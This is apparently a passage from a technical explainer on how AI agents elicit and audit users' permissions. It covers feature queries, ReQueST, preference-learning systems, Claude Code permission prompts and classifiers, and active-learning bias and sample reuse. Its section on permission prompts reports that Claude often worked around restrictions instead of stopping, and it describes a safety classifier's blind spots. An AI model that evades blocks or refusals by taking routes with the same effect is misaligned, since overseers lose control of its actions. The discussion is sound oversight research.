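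To decide what to ask, the robot first plans as if every unknown feature were free. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about. The robot then plans as if the carpet were locked, and the new plans involve a box and a door. It continues until no new features appear. Another box and another door appear in none of these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

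If the robot may ask about only a few features, it looks for the set with the smallest maximum regret. A set's maximum regret is how much worse off the robot could be, under the least favourable answers, than if it had asked about a different set of the same size. In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets, this method's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. An earlier regret-based method, from *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), also concentrated its questions. Out of 1,000 combinations of situation and action, it asked nothing about most and up to eight questions about a few that strongly affected the plan.

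Sometimes the agent has no plan that it knows is acceptable. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to find such a plan, or prove that none exists, by asking as few questions as possible. In an office version of their small example, the agent can send a customer a document by email or by post, but must first open the customer's record. It thinks the user is 50% likely to allow it to open the record, and 60% likely to allow each way of sending. Asking first about the permissions the user is most likely to grant takes 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about the record takes 1.7, because a no rules out both plans.

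These questions resemble the "feature queries" that Cakmak and Thomaz described for robot learners in 2012. The user judges one feature, such as whether the carpet may get dirty, instead of a whole plan. Zhang and colleagues didn't have people answer questions in their experiments, and their method assumes that permission for one change doesn't depend on another. A rule such as "log the access before you send an email" breaks that assumption.

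### Showing the behaviour before it happens

A user who can't say in advance what they would mind may recognize it when they see it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that generates imaginary behaviour and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses the model to produce four kinds of behaviour to show the user:

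- behaviour that the current reward models disagree about
- behaviour that the learner predicts the user will like most
- behaviour that it predicts the user will like least
- behaviour unlike anything the user has labelled

Only the first kind targets cases that are borderline for the learner. The second kind is at least as useful for permissions, because it can reveal a rule that allows too much.

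In one test, the agent learned to reach a goal from a starting point far from a trap, then had to start next to it. ReQueST had asked about imaginary positions inside the trap, so the agent recognized and avoided all the unsafe positions. Agents that had asked only about places they visited fell into the trap 75% of the time. Simulated users supplied all the labels. Reddy and colleagues could also adjust how realistic the imaginary behaviour was. Unrealistic examples helped in the trap task, but in a car-racing game the method did best when every example was physically possible.

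In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with data from real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional game without falling off the edge of the arena. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring so that the agent could learn how the game worked. Rating imaginary clips took another ten hours. Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial and error, and all of them happened when contractors slipped while exploring. An agent trained by trial and error fell more than 900 times before it learned not to, but it then collected all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

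The method works best when danger is visible in advance. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the robot lets go. Permanent deletion poses much the same problem, but an office agent can first do a dry run, listing the files it would delete and what it would lose with each one. The manager can then object to any item before the agent deletes anything.

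### Turning answers into reusable rules

Language-model agents can ask about preferences in ordinary conversation, as GPT-4 did in the GATE study. GATE kept the answers as a transcript that the model reread for each decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that turns the answers into a short list of written rules, such as "always serve drinks cold". If its decisions suddenly get worse, CLIPR can ask the user another question and propose a revised rule. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last check.

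Thirty people tried CLIPR, GATE and a system that learns from corrections, using kitchen scenarios. On familiar kinds of scenario, CLIPR picked the preferred action 84.0% of the time, GATE 69.5% and the correction system 61.4%. On unfamiliar kinds, the gap between CLIPR and GATE was smaller, at 87.3% and 85.3%. The other experiments used simulated users. In one, the simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, and the check on past decisions still let through eight of the system's 33 proposed revisions.

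For permissions, this check has two weaknesses. It counts all errors equally, so a revision that prevents three needless questions but allows one disastrous deletion would pass. It can also block a change of mind, because a new rule for gifts will conflict with some old decisions. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable, so a refund agent using their method would need to exclude past decisions that the manager no longer agrees with.

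Another approach is to predict a user's answers from what other people want. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns which preferences tend to go together, chooses questions by information gain, and predicts the preferences it never asks about. With five questions per user, responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a model that learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations, and choosing the questions adaptively saved about one more question. This is a sensible way to guess whether someone wants a detailed explanation, but a poor basis for permission to delete files, because knowing that most managers would allow something doesn't show that this one has. The agent can use such a guess to decide what to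 ask first.

How well models ask also depends on the task. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) found that four small, now outdated models uncovered a simulated user's hidden preferences in 32% to 98% of cases. In one example, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. One model discovered the food preference with its third question, while another first asked about regions, regional dishes and festivals, and discovered it only with its fifth.

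*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with real people, but they had only 10, 12 and 3 participants and concerned the design of AI-generated screens. When the researchers prompted the ten participants in the first study to consider changes, they came up with 332. Some had kept quiet about changes they wanted because they couldn't tell how much else the system would alter. In the second study, reactions to being asked varied more from person to person than from task to task, so an agent may need to learn how often each user wants to be asked.

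### Permission prompts in deployed agents

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading them.

Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a language model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 89% of the same commands.

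The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the experiment doesn't show how people or classifiers handle borderline ones.

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands automatically. Many of these rules let Claude run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

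In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the users or their tasks.

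The classifier is weakest at judging how far a user's consent extends. In the tests Anthropic published when it introduced the system, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to allow an action.

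Even an imperfect classifier can make questions more worthwhile. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions are unwanted. At those error rates, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. If the agent asked the user about all 48, one question in six would concern an unwanted action, compared with one in 1,000 if it asked about every action.

A block or a refusal helps only if the agent respects it. In most of the cases described in Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended model actions, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A block or refusal should therefore cover any action with the same effect as the particular command. If the manager refuses to let the agent email a file outside the company, the agent shouldn't upload it to a public website.

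### What a routine yes tells the agent

The calculation of when to ask was for a user who always answers correctly. If the user refuses only a share d of the unwanted actions they are asked about, asking costs c + p(1 − d)W, because the agent carries out the rest. In the permanent deletion example, there is a 0.1% chance that the user would object, and refraining costs $5. If the user catches every unwanted action, asking costs $2, so the agent should ask. If the user catches only 13.6% of them, asking costs about $19, so the agent should leave the folder alone.

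The agent also learns very little from routine approvals. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an action is unwanted. The testers' results, combined with the 3% of ordinary prompts that users refuse, give a rough estimate that users approve 86.4% of unwanted actions and 97% of wanted ones. A yes would then lower the 10% only to 9%, while a no would raise it to about 34%. If a more careful reviewer caught 90% of unwanted actions, a yes would lower it to about 1%.

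About 20 routine approvals would have the same effect as that one careful yes, but only if the user made each decision afresh. Someone who clicks "approve" out of habit doesn't, so even 20 approvals may provide little evidence. An agent that treats them as independent evidence will soon be confident about a permission nobody has considered. It should give less weight to approvals late in a long series of prompts, and it shouldn't widen a permission because of them. Instead, it can ask one deliberate question about the wider permission.

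Users seem to review plans more carefully than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than because it oversteps, but the higher rate is evidence that they read it. An agent with ten related actions could therefore present them as one plan and point out any that are irreversible.

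### A complete permission question

For a single action, the question should state what the agent wants to do, what effect it will have, what the alternative is, and how far the answer will extend. Suppose the agent finds a folder of old videos. Nobody has opened it for over a year, but it has no backup, so the deletion rule that the agent learned earlier doesn't cover it. The archive would keep the videos safe but costs money, which gives the agent a reason to ask:

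"May I permanently delete the folder 'Spring catalogue videos'? It holds 212 videos that nobody has opened since March 2025. There is no backup, so we couldn't get them back. I could move them to the archive instead for $15 a month. Your answer will apply only to this folder. You can say 'delete', 'archive', 'leave it' or 'it depends'. If it depends, what does it depend on?"

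## Checking the learned boundary and reusing the answers

The video folder is an unusual case, as are most cases an agent asks about. The answers help the agent find the boundary, but they are a poor measure of how well it handles ordinary cases. The difference between the cases it asked about and the cases it will meet in use is called sampling bias.

Suppose 10% of the office agent's actions are borderline. Its rule is wrong about 30% of those and 2% of the rest, so its true error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. The agent has asked the manager about 100 actions, 80 of them borderline. On average, its rule will be wrong about 24 of the borderline actions and 0.4 of the others, which is an error rate of 24.4%. A manager who relied on that figure might switch off an agent whose rule is right about 95% of the time.

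### Weighting the answers

The agent can correct the figure by weighting each answer. The weight is that kind of case's share of the cases seen in use, divided by its share of the questions.

| | Borderline | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions in use | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Share of questions | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Weight | 0.125 | 4.5 | |
| Expected errors in 100 questions | 24 | 0.4 | 24.4 |
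| Expected errors after weighting | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The weighted estimate is right on average, but any one estimate can be far off because it depends heavily on the 20 ordinary actions. If the rule is wrong about 24 borderline actions and no ordinary ones, the estimate is 3.0%. One mistake on an ordinary action raises it to 7.5%. The standard error is 2.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 100 actions chosen at random. With 27 borderline actions and 73 ordinary ones, it would be 1.7. Some extra borderline cases therefore make the estimate more precise, but this agent asked about too many.

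Weighting two groups is easy when the agent knows their sizes. A learner that scores every case separately has to know how likely it was to pick each one. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive the right weights for a learner that chooses from a pool. Dividing by the probability isn't enough there, because a case leaves the pool once the learner has asked about it. If the pool has N cases and the learner asks M questions, the weight of the m-th answer is

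v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the learner picked that case from the N − m + 1 still in the pool. If it picked at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. Cases that it was unlikely to pick count for more.

### Cases with no chance of selection

These weights remove the bias only if every case in the pool has some chance of selection. If the agent never asks about part of the pool, the estimate leaves out the errors there. Suppose the agent never asks about 2% of requests and is wrong about half of them. The weighted estimate of its error rate will then be one percentage point too low, however many other answers it collects.

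Most selection rules have this defect because they always select the highest-scoring case, which leaves the others no chance of being asked about. Farquhar and colleagues suggest occasionally choosing a case at random, or turning the scores into probabilities.

Occasional random picks make the estimate unbiased but not precise. Suppose the agent has 1,000 requests and can ask 30 questions. Nine times in ten it asks about the highest-scoring request, and otherwise it picks one at random. Each random pick then has a weight of about 10, while each high-scoring pick has a weight of 0.03 or less. About three of the 30 answers come from random picks, and these carry nearly 99% of the total weight, so the estimate is hardly better than one based on those three alone. The agent can avoid such extreme weights by making the probability of choosing a request fall gradually as its score falls.

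An agent can also decide whether to ask about each request as it arrives. In Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford's *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, the learner asks about each case with some probability and weights the answer by one over that probability. In a later version, the probability is high when a rule that gives the opposite verdict on the new case would fit the earlier answers almost as well as the current rule. The probability never reaches zero, so the learner eventually explores everything.

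### The cluster that the learner never finds

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which a learner keeps asking about the boundary and never finds the best rule. Their cases lie along a line in four groups, which could be 1,000 refund requests:

| Amount | Requests | Manager's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $20–$80 | 450 | Allow |
| $200–$250 | 50 | Refuse (all earrings, which the manager never takes back) |
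| $400–$450 | 50 | Allow up to $425, refuse above that |
| $780–$820 | 450 | Refuse |

The agent looks only at amounts and looks for a single limit. It starts with a few random requests, which probably come from the two large groups. Even ten random requests have a 60% chance of including no earrings. The agent therefore puts its first limit about halfway between $80 and $780, in the $400–$450 group. It then repeatedly asks about the request nearest to the limit and adjusts the limit. Every request it asks about is in that group, and it settles on $425.

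The $425 limit is wrong about all 50 pairs of earrings, an error rate of 5%. A limit of $100 would be wrong only about the 25 requests from $400 to $425, or 2.5%. More answers don't help, because the agent is already confident about the earrings and never asks about them. The mistakes at $425 are also the worse kind, because the agent pays 50 refunds that the manager would refuse.

This also happens outside constructed examples. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) state in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* that active learning fails to explore large regions in many applications.

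One remedy is to keep many possible limits instead of a single best guess. Dasgupta describes a learner that keeps every hypothesis whose error on the cases so far is close to the lowest, and asks about a case whenever two of them classify it differently. After the first few answers, every limit between $80 and $780 is still possible, so the agent would ask about the earrings.

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to sort the cases into a tree of groups before asking any questions. The learner asks about random members of each group, splits the mixed groups, and asks fewer questions about groups whose answers agree. At the end, every case gets the majority verdict of its group. If the tree contains a few almost uniform groups, the number of answers needed is roughly proportional to the number of those groups. The learner can still ask too many questions about ambiguous cases. In one of their examples,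 a group with evenly split verdicts gets ten times as many questions as an equally large group with 5% exceptions. Choosing cases at random works better if no split can separate the first group's verdicts but the exceptions in the second form a group of their own.

### Whether to correct the bias in training

The agent can also use the weights when it fits its rule, so that 80 borderline answers don't outweigh everything else. Farquhar and colleagues found that this helps some models and harms others. The weights clearly improved a straight line fitted to data that didn't lie on one, because without them the unusual points pulled the line away from the bulk of the data. But neural networks trained on images of digits did slightly worse on new images when the weights were used. In further tests, with images of clothing and other variations, weighting gave similar or slightly worse results.

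They attribute this to two biases that partly cancelled each other out. A flexible network fits its training cases too closely, which makes its error look too low. Active learning picks hard cases, which makes the error look too high. Removing only the second bias therefore leaves the error looking too low. A straight line can't fit its training cases as closely, so there was little bias to cancel.

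A refund rule with one limit and a few conditions is more like the straight line. If some available rule fits every case and the answers are correct, the weights make little difference, because the answers rule out every limit but the right one. The weights matter when every available rule is wrong somewhere, as with the earrings, and the agent has to choose which mistakes to make. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting in nearly all cases when measuring the error of a finished rule. But the weights correct only for how the agent chose its questions. If the agent measures the error on answers it has already learned from, the measured error will still be too low.

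### When to stop asking

An agent can stop when its hypotheses agree, when its rule stops changing, when it runs out of questions, or when it passes a test on random cases.

| Stopping rule | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No remaining disagreement | The remaining hypotheses give the same verdict on every case | The right rule was never among them, or a wrong answer removed it |
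| Stable predictions | More answers of the same kind no longer change the rule | The agent is asking in the wrong place |
| Exhausted budget | Nothing about accuracy | The agent stops too early or too late |
| Random audit | An upper limit on the error rate | Rare errors escape it |

The binary search for the refund limit always ends with no disagreement, even when a careless yes to $512 leads the agent to the wrong limit.

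In 2009, Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker proposed ending active learning once the model's predictions stabilize. Similarly, an agent could check after every few answers how many of last quarter's requests it would now decide differently, and stop asking when that number stays near zero. This avoids questions whose answers would change nothing. But in the earrings example, the predictions stabilize while the error stays at 5%.

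Labelling usually stops when the budget runs out, but Totakura and colleagues warn that this may not give the best result. In their experiments with news texts, accuracy rose over ten rounds of labelling when the model started with 50 or 100 correct labels, but hardly changed when it started with 500. The extra labels came from people who made mistakes, so labelling past a certain point can lower accuracy. According to Gruber and colleagues, the other common practice is to stop once the model reaches a target accuracy. To do this, the agent has to measure accuracy on suitable cases.

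The agent can combine these rules by starting an audit once predictions are stable, then using the audit to decide whether the learned rule is good enough.

### Fifty-nine random cases

In a final audit, the manager judges a random sample of cases and the agent compares those verdicts with its own. If the rule is wrong about at least 5% of cases, the chance of finding no error in n random cases is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 59 cases. If all 59 verdicts match, the agent can claim with 95% confidence that the rule's error rate is below 5%. The 95% describes the audit procedure, which passes a rule with an error rate of 5% or more at most one time in 20.

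The claim rests on several assumptions:

- The cases are a random sample of those the agent will meet. Last quarter's requests won't do if the shop has started to sell furniture.
- The agent settled on its rule before the audit and learned nothing from the 59 cases.
- The agent chose the number in advance. If it starts again after every error, it will pass eventually.
- The manager judges every case correctly, without seeing the agent's verdict.

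The number is smaller than the 74 cases for the first random check of the deletion rule because that calculation had to allow for further checks. At 11 seconds a case, the audit takes the manager about 11 minutes. If the manager will answer only 30 questions, and the agent uses them all for the audit and finds no errors, it can claim only that the error rate is below 9.5%.

One error in 59 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 5% to about 7.8%. To allow for one error and still claim a limit of 5%, an agent has to plan for 93 cases. With no errors allowed, lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 cases, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

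The assumption that the manager answers correctly is the hardest to meet. The manager in the earlier example becomes gradually less likely to approve a refund as the amount passes $400. If requests are spread evenly up to $1,023, an agent with a limit of exactly $400 will disagree with this manager on 2.7% of them because the manager's answers vary. The agent has a 20% chance of getting through 59 cases without a disagreement, and no other limit would do better. If the agent leaves everything from $356 to $444 to the manager, and the audit covers only the requests the agent decides itself, the chance rises to 77%. The agent should show the manager each disagreement and ask whether it was a slip. It should do the same with some of the agreements, because rechecking only disagreements can raise its score but never lower it.

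The audit also counts every error equally, so the sample should come from the actions the agent would take without asking, where mistakes do more harm. Even then, if one action in 1,000 is a disastrous deletion, a sample of 59 has only a 6% chance of including one. The agent should therefore still ask about permanent deletions, even after an audit finds no errors.

### Training one model with another model's questions

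When the office replaces the agent's underlying model, it would like to keep the manager's answers instead of starting again. Research on this problem uses one model to select cases for labelling and trains another on the labels. The usual test is whether the second model does better than it would with the same number of labels for randomly chosen cases.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, ran this test on four collections of short texts. They used a support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary, and two neural networks, one convolutional and one recurrent. Each model started with labels for a random 2.5% of the pool and chose the remaining cases to label by uncertainty, by disagreement within a committee or, for the networks, by BALD. Each model then trained on the cases chosen by each of the others. The table shows the recurrent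 network's accuracy when cases were chosen by uncertainty and 20% of the pool was labelled.

| Texts | Random labels | Its own choices | Support vector machine's choices | Convolutional network's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.2% | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Subjective or objective statements | 86.7% | 87.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Types of question | 71.5% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 71.0% |
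| Product reviews | 68.0% | 66.3% | 66.6% | 66.5% |

Across all the tabulated text results, models trained on examples they had chosen themselves beat those trained on randomly chosen examples 60.9% of the time, compared with 37.5% when another model had chosen the examples. Many of the differences were under one percentage point, so these counts exaggerate the contrast. A few were large. On product reviews, the convolutional network reached 74.1% with randomly chosen examples but only 65.2% with examples chosen by a committee of recurrent networks.

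The results were better when the task was to find names in text. With 20% of the pool labelled, every model did better when trained on examples another model had chosen than on examples chosen at random, though never by more than 1.1 points. Lowell and colleagues also point out that an office can't tell whether active learning will help with its task without labelling a large random sample, which is what active learning was supposed to avoid.

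Earlier, Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, had tried 60 combinations of selecting model, learning model and data set, using four simple kinds of model and five general data sets. They averaged 20 runs for each. Their score compares how far another model's choices beat random labels with how far the learning model's own choices do:

score = (gain from the other model's choices) / (gain from its own choices) − 1

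A score of 0 means that the other model chose equally well, and −1 means its choices were no better than random. Fifteen of the 60 combinations scored −1 or lower. Eight of those used the same data set, so the problem was less general than it first appears. In another eight combinations, the other model chose at least as well as the learning model did. Reuse again worked better for finding names, failing in only four of 40 combinations, all with the same learning model on the same texts.

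Tomanek and Morik tried to predict which combinations of models would work. They compared how similarly two models ranked the cases, how similar their chosen samples were, and which features they relied on. None of these reliably predicted success. A pair could also work well when one model chose the samples for the other, but badly when the roles were swapped.

### Results with language models

Reuse worked more often between three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) tested 72 combinations of models, selection methods and text collections, with up to 1,500 labels each. Training on examples chosen by another model gave significantly better results than training on randomly chosen ones in 40 combinations and significantly worse results in 17. When the comparison left out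 the first 500 labels, the counts were 56 and 5. The selection method mattered more than the pair of models. Choosing examples by uncertainty alone gave worse results than random choice in 11 of 24 combinations, but a method that also looked for variety did so in only two. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that choosing by uncertainty alone concentrates on one stretch of the boundary at a time, and that which stretch comes first depends on the model.

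*σTransfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to choose cases for a much larger one of the same design. Under its training method, networks approach the same limit as they get wider, so their uncertainty becomes more alike. The loss from following the small network's choice is at most twice the largest difference between the two networks' scores. This supports using a small model to choose questions for a larger one of the same design, but it gives no guarantee for a replacement with a different design.

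*Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) reports that training data selected with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved larger Qwen models and also two models of different designs, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3-8B. However, the method selects from examples that already have answers, and an agent deciding what to ask doesn't have those answers yet.

Cases that are hard for a model may not be the best ones to train on. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three sets of multiple-choice questions. They tried five ways of picking difficult examples, and random choice was often as good or better. To find out why, they sorted the examples into clusters and measured how closely each subset matched the whole collection. Accuracy was lower when the match was worse, with correlations between mismatch and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90. Taking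 one example from each cluster did about as well as random choice on these questions, but it beat every other method on a much more varied collection when the subsets were small.

*Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Active learning chose sentences that the model translated badly or only moderately well, but the model improved more after training on sentences it already translated well. One possible reason is that some of the difficult examples contained errors.

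All these language models are small by today's standards. Oh and colleagues also found little benefit from active selection, but they leave open whether their result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more. None of the experiments transferred one person's permissions from an old agent to its replacement.

### Why a successor may need other answers

van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, argue that no method of selection can suit every later model. To save questions, a learner has to ask less about some regions than a random sample would. A model that depends on those regions will then learn more from the random sample. Weights don't solve this. If the agent has three answers about gifts where a random sample would have 30, it can count each one ten times, but the new model still sees only three gifts. If one of the three answers is a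 mistake, it also counts ten times.

Suppose the old agent judged refunds by price and asked the manager about unworn coats near $400. The new agent can also read photographs, and is uncertain how much wear the manager will accept. The old answers don't help with that, because every coat was unworn. They are still correct, and if the manager allowed a refund at $400 and refused one at $401 for an unworn coat, the new agent can use that verdict as well as the old one could. It still needs answers about worn coats, which the old agent had no reason to ask about.

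The new model may also draw the wrong conclusion from the mix of answers. The ten questions that found the $400 limit produced three approvals and seven refusals. If most customers ask for less than $100, the manager approves most requests, but a model given those ten verdicts as typical examples could conclude that the manager usually refuses. The office should tell the new model how the old agent chose the questions.

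### Keeping the answers usable

Much of this trouble is avoidable if the agent records a few extra facts with each answer.

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The whole case, as the manager saw it | A new model may use facts that the old one ignored |
| The exact answer, including "don't know" and any reason | The new model can see which cases the manager hasn't settled |
| The date | The office can set aside answers from before a change of standard |
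| How the agent chose the case, and with what probability | The agent can weight the answer correctly |
| The model and the version of the rule | The office can see whose uncertainty shaped the questions |

"Don't know" answers are easy to lose. Totakura and colleagues' workers declined to label between 3% and 8% of the texts, and the experiments left out any text that the chosen worker had declined. If the agent replaces sampled cases that the manager can't decide, the audit's 5% limit covers only cases that the manager can decide.

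The agent should also mix random cases into its ordinary questions from the start. If the manager answers 30 questions a week and six are random, the agent has 60 random cases after ten weeks, enough for an audit. It has to keep these answers out of what it learns from. If they reveal a group of cases that the agent would never have asked about, such as the earrings, it should learn from them after all and collect new random cases for the audit.

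When the office changes the model, the agent needs a new audit even if the written rule stays the same, because the new model may apply it differently. The office can reuse the stored random cases if the new model has never seen the answers and neither the manager's standard nor the mix of requests has changed. But it shouldn't use one set of cases to choose among many models. If 20 candidates are each wrong on 5% of cases, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one makes no errors on the same 59 cases.

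The office can also run both models on last quarter's requests and show the manager some of the cases where the models disagree. This finds changes in behaviour quickly and with few questions, but it can't find mistakes that both models make, so the random audit is still necessary. Until the new model passes the audit, the agent should ask before taking any action that the old model would not have taken without asking.
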